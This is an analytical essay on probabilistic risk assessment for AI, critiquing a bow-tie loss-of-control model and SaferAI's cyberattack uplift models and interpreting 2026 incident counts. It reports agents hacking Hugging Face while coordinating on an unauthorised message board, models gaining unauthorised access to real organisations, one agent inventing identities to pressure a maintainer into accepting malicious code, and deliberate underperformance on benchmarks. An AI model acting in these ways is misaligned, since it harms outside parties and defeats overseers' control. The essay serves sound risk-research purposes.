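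Froolow still slightly preferred the geometric mean but didn't want the argument to depend on that choice. Froolow replied that any single number hides what matters most. For example, a house might have ordinary wiring, with a 1% chance of fire each year, or wiring by a terrible electrician, with a 50% chance. A buyer who plans for the average risk will prepare badly for both cases, and would do better to find out who did the wiring. Froolow thinks funders should likewise spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low.

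This is good advice if the 5,000 forecasts represent different ways the world might be. Another reader gave a reason to doubt that they do. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040. A second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Both would write 50% on the survey, although only the second believes in high-risk and low-risk worlds. The spread between respondents measures how much they disagree, which may be quite different from how uncertain each one is.

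Critics also objected that a chain of six requirements almost automatically produces low probabilities, especially when respondents forget to assume that the earlier requirements have been met. Froolow answered that a search of two forums had found no models with probabilities except Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, and that people who believe in many separate routes to disaster should publish their own models. That request was fair, but the lack of alternatives doesn't make the one available structure more likely to be right.

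### A bow-tie with six threats

A June 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed is much closer to an industrial risk assessment. It uses a bow-tie diagram, with the top event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive barriers are placed between the threats and the top event, and mitigating barriers between the top event and the consequences. The left half works as a fault tree and the right half as an event tree.

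The top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Each of the six threats has a starting probability and two or three preventive barriers, which include technical safeguards, testing, monitoring and regulation. A threat causes loss of control if all its barriers fail. With every input at its most likely value, the calculation is:

| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
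|---|---|---|---|
| AI that rapidly improves itself | 15% | 11% | 1.6% |
| AI that seeks power and resources | 18% | 11% | 2.0% |
| AI that pretends to be aligned | 20% | 14% | 2.7% |
| AI whose values people can no longer change | 12% | 12% | 1.5% |
| AI that defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 16% | 2.2% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. The preprint gives each input a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. This keeps every draw between 0 and 1. It also rules out values outside the chosen range, so a barrier given a 50% to 70% chance of failing can never be sampled at 90%.

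A simulation with 1,000 draws gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. Although the inputs came from experts, this range is far narrower than the disagreement among experts, because the model draws about two dozen inputs independently and their errors mostly cancel. The preprint nonetheless presents the narrow range as a sign of robustness.

If all the inputs were instead high or low together, the same triangular distributions would give a 90% range of about 6% to 24%. The right range is probably between the two, because several barriers appear under more than one threat with identical estimates. If the estimate for one of these barriers is too optimistic under one threat, it is too optimistic under the others.

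In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving all six starting probabilities to the low ends of their ranges reduces the risk to 8.2%, and moving them to the high ends raises it to 17.9%. Both figures are outside the supposed 90% range, even though no barrier has changed. Changing the estimates for alignment techniques in the same way moves the risk by about 10% of its value in either direction. The change is 5% to 6% for international governance and shutdown mechanisms, and about 4% for access controls.

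These rankings partly reflect how often each barrier appears in the diagram. Alignment techniques appear under three threats and access controls under only one, so alignment would have more influence in the model even if the two barriers were equally effective.

The preprint also assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive, although one AI could seek power while pretending to be aligned. The starting probabilities add up to 89%, but their upper ends add up to 128%, and the total for mutually exclusive events can't exceed 100%. Treating the six paths as independent instead lowers the overall estimate only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.8%.

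The preprint makes a more serious mistake in calculating the severity of the consequences. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that the mitigating barriers would prevent about three-quarters of the harm. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control, which is about 13%. Removing that factor gives a score of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds six consequences. The low score mostly reflects the 87% chance that control is never lost, so it can't show that the outcome of losing control would be mild.

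The preprint reports that its results align with expert estimates, but this is weak support because its inputs come from the same literature, including Carlsmith's report and surveys of AI researchers. Some of those sources estimate the overall risk, which already allows for safeguards. The preprint then applies barriers to figures partly inferred from these estimates, so it may count some safeguards twice. According to its notes, many of the barrier values are also inferred, since no source gave them directly.

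### Barriers that fail together

The preprint treats barriers as independent and acknowledges that this may understate the risk. As a simpler example, suppose three barriers each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables all three. That cause disables them all 1% of the time, and the remaining failures coincide about 0.07% of the time. All three then fail together about 1.1% of the time, roughly 11 times as often as if they were independent, even though each barrier still fails 10% of the time.

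Improving the barriers separately then achieves very little. Halving the failures that each barrier doesn't share with the others reduces the total from 1.07% to 1.01%, and adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness has about the same effect. Halving the failures from the shared cause nearly halves the total.

Barriers against a misaligned AI could fail from a shared cause. The same developer might build and test all of them under the same deadline, or they might all rely on one mistaken assumption about what the AI can do. Unlike a flood or a stuck valve, a capable AI trying to get past one barrier might also look for ways past the rest.

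The preprint's barriers fail much more than 10% of the time, so a shared cause can't multiply its total by 11, but it can still change the total substantially. With every input still at its most likely value, the earlier rule for unknown dependence gives a total of up to about 38%. That rule takes the smallest failure probability among each threat's barriers. The lower limit is zero, because each threat's barriers might never all fail at the same time. The reported range of 11.3% to 14.4% therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about dependence that the preprint doesn't support with evidence.

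## Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals and governments break into computers every day, and police forces, security companies and victims publish some figures about it, whereas nobody has records of losing control of advanced AI. An analyst can therefore start with the damage that attackers do without AI and estimate how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of attack. The report, from the research organisation SaferAI, is probably the most detailed attempt so far to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

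### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Each of the nine models multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to 15, the chance of success to 10% and the damage per success to $600,000, the expected damage rises to $270 million a year, or 5.4 times as much.

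Murray and colleagues divide the increase due to AI, called "uplift", among the four factors by comparing the logarithms of the increase in each. In the example, the higher chance of success accounts for 41% of the uplift, the extra groups and extra attempts for 24% each, and the greater damage for 11%. A defender could use this breakdown to decide whether to focus on blocking attacks or limiting their damage.

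The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. Murray and colleagues define these steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". They assume that the attack succeeds only if every step in the model does, and they estimate each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded. Like Carlsmith's six premises, the steps form a single cut set.

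Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in more detail and give some of the figures without AI for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays. For attacks on small firms, they estimate a 50% chance (range 20% to 90%) of running harmful code on the firm's machines, a 70% chance (25% to 90%) of then gaining administrator privileges, and a 90% chance (75% to 95%) of then collecting useful files. The best guesses for these three steps multiply to about 32%. They warn that the source material for each estimate is weak, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

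A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each set of figures without AI. To test this check, the team secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, raising one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cutting a third from 90% to 25%. He objected to all three. The team concluded that the review worked as planned, but the test was rather easy because they had warned him that some values might be false and two of the changes were large. The published log covers only the three altered steps, so it doesn't show how often he would have objected to a genuine figure.

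### The nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then removing combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical. The table shows how each model's expected damage changes if attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI systems of late 2025:

| Scenario | Attacker | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | A lone amateur | Up (largest increase) |
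| Stealing data for extortion | One to three criminals | Up |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three criminals | Up |
| Forcing a company's online services offline | About ten professionals | Up |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | Up |
| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Down |
| Sabotage of a smaller power utility | A leading state hacking unit | Up |
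| Sabotage of a large power utility | A leading state hacking unit | Up |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A top state's best unit | Down |

Murray and colleagues estimated uplift in seven of nine scenarios, but they included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. A high proportion was therefore likely from the start and may not hold for cyberattacks in general. The models are more informative about where the uplift comes from. None of the four factors dominates across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor.

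### From test scores to attack probabilities

To estimate uplift, the team measured what an AI system can do using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the team asked what its value would be if a particular task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could reliably solve.

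When a better system appears, an analyst can therefore update the models by looking up its score and reading off the corresponding estimates, without consulting the experts again. But a benchmark score is only indirect evidence about crime. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although invoice fraud depends on deception and shows the largest uplift.

Converting a score into a "hardest task" is also a problem, because AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from an OpenAI system that found five of the flaws. In their difficulty ranking, which they produced mostly with AI, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120, so they treated the system as able to find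 the 14 easiest flaws.

It had found only two of those 14. Murray and colleagues admit that the procedure is imperfect, but the mismatch also casts doubt on the ranking. If a system can find flaw 41 but miss most of the first 14, then the AI that experts are asked to imagine, which can do everything up to a certain task, may not match any real system.

### Nine experts for one model

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates for a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, and nine agreed. The model has ten factors, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each benchmark, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates. For each one, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and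 made a second round of estimates alone.

Unlike the reactor experts of 1990, the cybersecurity experts discussed each other's estimates. This may have drawn them towards a group opinion, although nobody had to agree or change an answer.

The experts' estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage varied much more than their estimates for probabilities. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly arithmetic, because a probability of 70% can't double, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. But the experts also disagreed about what would hold criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new groups, while others argued the main barrier was joining an established criminal network, which takes reputation and money as well as skill.

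A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert put a factor at about a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as a sensible outlier might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. This check measures consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong together.

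The team turned the answers into distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling, taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert. This avoids the mixing of different people's answers in Froolow's survey and can change the mean a great deal. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged, and another thinks it will triple each one. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an uplift of either 1 or 81, with a mean of 41, whereas mixing the answers at random gives a mean of 16.

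### Simulated experts for the other eight

Consulting experts for one model takes weeks or months, so the team used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other models. They gave it five invented personas, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked each for a range, a best guess and reasons. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues tested the simulated experts against human experts on the small-firm ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Errors of that size compound when the model multiplies its factors. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the expected damage would be 97% too low, because 0.3³ is 0.027. In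 the actual comparison, the uplift based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times the uplift based on the simulated experts'.

The gap is more surprising because the human version assumed a weaker puzzle-solver. In the setting for late-2025 AI, the hardest Cybench puzzle in the human version had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for the hardest puzzle in the simulated version.

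The simulated experts also agreed more closely than the humans did, and their uncertainty didn't grow steadily as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be because five personas played by one AI system share the same knowledge and blind spots. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right. For eight of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts provided the only estimates of uplift, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

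The charts can make the distributions look even narrower, because their error bars cover the middle 50% of the results, whereas an error factor describes the middle 90%. For a lognormal with an EF of 10, the middle half extends only a factor of 2.6 above and below the median. The human experts' mean for small-firm ransomware lies above the top of the error bar, which would require an EF of more than 9 if the distribution were lognormal.

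### Why two of the models show less risk

The simulated experts' answers lowered the expected damage from espionage and large-firm ransomware in two ways. The experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead and slow down skilled attackers, which is at least possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the means.

The second effect can make AI look harmless for no good reason. For quantities, the team use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

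mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely damage is $1 million, with limits of zero and $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million but has limits of $0.5 million and $3 million, the mean falls to about $1.4 million. AI then appears to cut the mean damage by nearly two-thirds, even though the expert's estimate implies that it makes a typical attack worse.

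Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and advise readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers yet. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which steps of an attack to defend first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar view of the 1975 reactor study. But the narrowing affects some scenarios and factors more than others, so it can distort comparisons too.

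### What a bounded distribution leaves out

The team use beta distributions for probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. Both beta and PERT distributions can be heavily skewed. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues mention the lognormal as an alternative for costs, but they preferred a single family of distributions to keep the first version simple.

This is a good choice for probabilities. It is less suitable for damage, because a PERT distribution has a highest possible value and losses have no obvious ceiling. The table compares a lognormal loss that has a median of $1 million and an EF of 10 with a PERT distribution that has the same 95th percentile and whose lowest and most likely values are both close to zero:

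| Loss | Lognormal | PERT |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 million | $2.9 million |
| Mean | $2.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 95th percentile | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99th percentile | $26 million | $13 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $76 million | $17 million |
| Highest possible | no limit | $22 million |

The PERT distribution has a higher mean than the lognormal here because it makes middling losses more likely. But it gives zero probability to any loss above $22 million. Under the lognormal, 1.3% of losses exceed that figure, and they account for about a fifth of the mean.

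An even more important limitation is that the ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. If losses from individual attacks followed the lognormal in the table and everyone knew its average exactly, the model's range for damage would shrink to a single number, even though one attack in 1,000 would still cost $76 million or more.

The average loss per attack is the right input for calculating expected damage, but an expert who estimates it by thinking about ordinary cases will probably leave out the rare disasters it should include. If one attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion, such attacks add $1 million to the average, which could easily double it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where rare losses are this large, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

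GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, so a single one can do damage around the world. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

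Asking people about a $10 billion loss makes them think about the tail but gives them no more data about it. The survey's answers are also conditional on the assumption about AI's abilities, so they don't show how likely such a worm is overall.

### Other simplifications

When an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, the models calculate the chance that at least one of them works. Analysts often add a "leak" term to cover routes that nobody has listed, like Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" accidents. The team set the leak term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not included every route.

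The omission matters most for well-defended targets. If two known routes work 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 28%, and a 1% leak raises it to only 28.7%. If the known routes work 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, the same leak raises the chance from 0.3% to 1.3%. This error therefore affects the models of sabotage and espionage more than the model of invoice fraud. AI could also create new routes, which would make a leak estimated from past attacks too small.

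The models also leave out most of the ways one factor could affect another. If AI doubled the chance of success, ransomware would become more profitable, and more criminals would probably take it up. If the number of groups doubled as a result, the expected damage would rise fourfold instead of twofold. But companies losing more money would improve their defences, perhaps with AI, and the models keep those defences fixed. The team left these effects out for practical reasons, since each one would need another estimate from experts who already had dozens to make.

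The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI developer's safeguards, because determined people can still do so with most systems. This makes the estimates too high for any system whose safeguards work. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe a possible error in the other direction. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark score will be too low. This would lower the estimates in all nine models at once.

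A more detailed model isn't always better. Murray and colleagues point out that breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each estimate easier but can exclude routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, in which case the product of their answers may not describe any attack. It would help to ask the same experts to estimate the total damage directly and compare their answers with the model's result. A large gap would show that the model's structure or the experts' overall impressions needed correcting.

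### Using the models to set limits

Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually use such models to set limits on harm, as they do in aviation. American rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. For AI, this would mean deciding how much additional harm is acceptable, dividing that total among the scenarios, and calculating how effective safeguards must be to keep each scenario below its share.

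Suppose a government would tolerate at most $10 billion a year in additional damage from cybercrime, and ransomware against small firms accounts for 2% of the total. The limit for that scenario would be $200 million. If the model estimated $1 billion in additional damage without safeguards, the safeguards would have to prevent at least 80% of it. If the scenario accounted for only 1% of the total, they would have to prevent 90%. These shares are hard to estimate because the team had to make its nine scenarios very specific, and together they cover only part of cybercrime.

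Regulators would need to know how much damage cybercrime already causes. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that it is unclear where to draw the line for AI's contribution, and considers a 10% increase as one possibility. That limit would allow another $10 billion of damage a year if cybercrime now costs $100 billion a year, or another $100 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

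### Old scores and newer systems

The "current" AI capabilities in the risk models were out of date almost immediately. Murray and colleagues set the benchmark inputs in October 2025, when the BountyBench result was already several months old. Cybench scores had been rising quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a slightly smaller set of tasks in 2025.

By July 2026, the industry had begun to redesign its measurements, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests systems for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a harder benchmark in late June, and other groups were developing their own. According to Axios, Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that AI systems were taking only months to master tests that their designers had expected to stay difficult for years. The survey about worms is also dated, since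 GovAI ran it in 2025, before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

An analyst could update SaferAI's models by moving to a setting for more capable AI. The highest setting assumes a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Expected damage is much higher at this setting than at the one for late 2025, but the human experts' estimates are also the most uncertain. The models give the same result for a system that barely solves every task and one that is far more capable, so the team would need harder benchmarks and a new round of estimates to model systems beyond that level.

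## What the AI estimates lack that the reactor estimates had

A reactor analyst who has worked out how often a type of pump fails can use the figure for years, because the pumps hardly change. SaferAI's cyberattack models need new estimates whenever AI systems outgrow the benchmarks. Stability is only one of the things that made reactors easier to assess:

| Input | Reactors | Space Shuttle | Colliders | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Losing control of AI |
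|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on initiating events | Good for power losses, poor for large earthquakes | Flight records from a small fleet | Number of collisions known in advance | Patchy crime figures | None |
| Failure rates of components or barriers | Test and maintenance records | Tests and flight experience | None, so physicists used cosmic rays | Benchmark scores and expert judgement | Expert judgement |
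| Data on dependence | Some records of common-cause failures | Little | None | Almost none | None |
| Defined set of scenarios | Long list, extended after accidents | Long list, extended after accidents | A few, defined by physics | Nine narrow scenarios | A few broad ones |
| Stable system | Mostly | Changed after each accident | Yes, at a given energy | No | No |
| Outcomes for validation | A few core melts and many precursors | Two losses in 135 flights | Survival of the Moon and stars | Many attacks, but AI's part is unclear | None |

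Some reactor estimates were also weak, including some in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. But the study could at least check its figures for pumps and generators, so most of the doubt was about dependence and missing scenarios. Analysts of AI risk have the same doubts, and much weaker data for the basic inputs.

### Starting events and barriers

A reactor's loss of outside electricity is easy to count because it happens at a known time and somebody logs it. It is much less clear when an AI system "starts to seek power" or how anyone would count such events. The bow-tie model's starting probabilities of 10% to 20% are therefore not based on counts.

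Cybercrime does leave records, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, lists several problems with them. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, companies report selectively, and public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. Data on attacks without AI will also become scarcer as criminals adopt AI. Eventually, the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without AI.

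Barriers are also hard to test, because an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. This was one of the workshop participants' worries about benchmarks. Testing a diesel generator doesn't make it run any better, so an engineer can start it 100 times and count the failures. The participants thought benchmarks could show whether an AI system has an ability, but not how likely people are to do harm with it.

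Analysts fill these gaps with expert judgement. But experts also need data to calibrate their judgements, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. Simulated experts are cheaper, but using them is circular, because an AI system is then estimating the danger of others much like itself.

### Lower bounds that may not be bounds

The workshop report argues that many AI risk models are effectively lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Cybersecurity has the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

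It is safer to call these totals incomplete than to call them lower bounds, because a partial list of scenarios gives a lower bound only if the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. If a model covers half of the real risk but overstates that half by a factor of five, its total is 2.5 times too high. This could easily happen in SaferAI's models, which include the assumption that attackers can get past developers' safeguards. The bow-tie model may count some safeguards twice, which would make its estimate too low.

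The participants thought that incomplete models could still help people choose which defences to build first. Showing that a system is safe enough to release requires something closer to an upper bound on its risk.

### Too many pairs

A model with n uncertain inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs that might be correlated. Five inputs make 10 pairs. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms has ten inputs, which make 45 pairs. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming that the inputs are independent. According to the workshop report, this assumption is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it.

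Even weak correlations matter when there are many of them. In the earlier example, the product of ten independent factors with an EF of 3 had an EF of about 32. If every pair instead has a correlation of only 0.1 on the log scale, the product's EF rises to about 120 and its mean is seven times as high. With a correlation of 0.5, the EF is about 3,500. Few experts could say whether the right correlation is 0.1 or 0.3, and asking them for all 45 pairwise correlations would add 45 guesses to the model. The workshop's answer was to use fewer inputs, which seems right, although a model with fewer inputs gives less guidance about where to intervene.

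Successive attempts by one attacker can also depend on each other, because an attacker, unlike a reactor pump, can learn from failed attempts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that someone whose first 100 phishing emails fail can use what they learned to write a better one. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%. If the attacker learns enough to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success with each new attempt, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

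### A barrier that held until the next model

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published test results that illustrate this instability. In its "Zero Energy" test, an AI system has to take control of the research computers in a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

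If an analyst had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol and seen it fail 20 times out of 20, the 3/n rule would have put its chance of success at no more than about 15%. That limit would have been reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not have helped the analyst estimate how often its successors would succeed. The median cost of a successful run also fell, from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts.

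The test doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a human helper or a larger budget might have improved them. An analyst would need to know the size of each effect to turn the test result into a failure probability for a real network.

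Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. They also doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up. AISI's network took five months to design, build and secure, and the first AI system to try it solved it.

### Checking a model without outcomes

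An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. The catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, so the workshop considered weaker checks, including sensitivity analysis and the stability of Shapley values.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In a risk model, they divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much additional variance each one explains, and averages over every possible order. In the two-pump system with independent uncertainties, a pump explains 12% of the variance if it comes before the other pump and 88% if it comes after, so each pump's share is 50% and the valve's is almost zero. Shapley values are easier to report than separate first-order and total-effect indices because the shares add up to 100%.

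To test whether the ranking of inputs is stable, the analyst repeats the calculation with estimates from different experts. The model is at least consistent if the same inputs rank highest each time. If the ranking changes with every expert, the analyst can't use it to decide which uncertainty to study first. Sensitivity analysis can also identify poorly known inputs that hardly affect the result, as it did for reactors.

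A model can pass both tests and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The earlier product of three lognormals with error factors of 3, 10 and 30 has Shapley shares of 7%, 29% and 64% on a log scale. If every expert sets all three medians ten times too low, the product is 1,000 times too low, but the shares don't change. The tests also can't detect a missing scenario.

The workshop also suggested building several models with different structures and comparing their results. The models might give different figures for the total damage but still show the same defence preventing more of it. This would be useful evidence if the models were independent. But the bow-tie model's results matched expert estimates partly because those estimates were among its inputs, so agreement between models can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

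Experiments can check individual parts of a model. For example, a trial could give AI to half of a group of novice hackers, and analysts could compare the difference in success rate between the two halves with the model's estimate. The trial would test that one factor, but it would not test the estimates of how many criminals will try or how much each success will cost.

### Incidents without denominators

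Nuclear regulators learn from near misses as well as accidents, and in 2026 the AI industry had several incidents that could serve the same purpose. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, helped to investigate one of them. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

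This shows that such an attack is possible, but estimating its frequency also requires a denominator, such as the number of similar runs in which agents could have attacked someone. Counting each agent as a separate failure would be misleading because the agents were working together, so the same incident would be counted many times.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. These counts give a rate of about 1 in 47,000 runs, with a 95% Poisson interval from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

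The total number of runs may still be the wrong denominator. The three incidents happened because a configuration error connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. A model in a properly sealed test could not attack anyone, so those runs provide little evidence about how it would behave with access. If only 1 run in 100 had a route to the internet, the rate among runs with access would be about 1 in 470.

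METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A count of zero can give an upper limit on the rate of hacking, but only if we also know in how many runs hacking was possible. Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable information about what people have seen AI systems do. For estimating risk, that information should include the uneventful runs.

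### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives both the number of test runs and the number in which an incident occurred. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

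Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. This is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's rate, but the two figures measure different things because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded.

The average also combines very different models. Two of AISI's 19 recorded actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gives this breakdown:

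| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8% overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If every run had used Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been more than twice as high. Siu and colleagues objected to worldwide reactor accident rates for a similar reason.

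These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as about 30 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to 2.6–23%.

We can infer even less from the rate about ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and was not monitoring the runs live. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI notes that these configurations are not commercially available and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

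To apply the rate to deployment, an analyst would need to know how often people give agents tasks under similar conditions. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year. An 8% rate on the tasks that resemble AISI's test would mean about 80 cases a year if one task in a million resembles it, and about 80,000 if one in a thousand does. The rate on all other tasks might not be zero, and nobody has measured it.

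The AI estimates also lack a model of how likely an unsanctioned action is to cause real harm. Nuclear analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the corresponding probability for each precursor. In AISI's worst case, the remaining safeguard was one careful maintainer. Perhaps one maintainer in five would have approved the code, or perhaps one in 500, and that difference alone changes the estimated chance of harm by a factor of 100.

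The result doesn't transfer even to AISI's own later tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work in the autumn (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A lower rate after these changes could reflect better models, tighter controls or both.

### Bands and recorded assumptions

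One response to such poor data is to give a rough range instead of a precise number, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the method. Assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these features to harm, and also work backwards from each harm to the features that would make it possible. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions and doubts.

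The records are the best part of this method. Lewis and colleagues couldn't follow many of the calculations in the 1975 reactor study, so they couldn't correct them. If an assessor had written down "no available model can break into a well-defended network by itself", the Zero Energy result would have been an obvious reason to reopen the assessment. The catalogue should also help assessors find scenarios they would otherwise miss, although it can't show that they have found them all.

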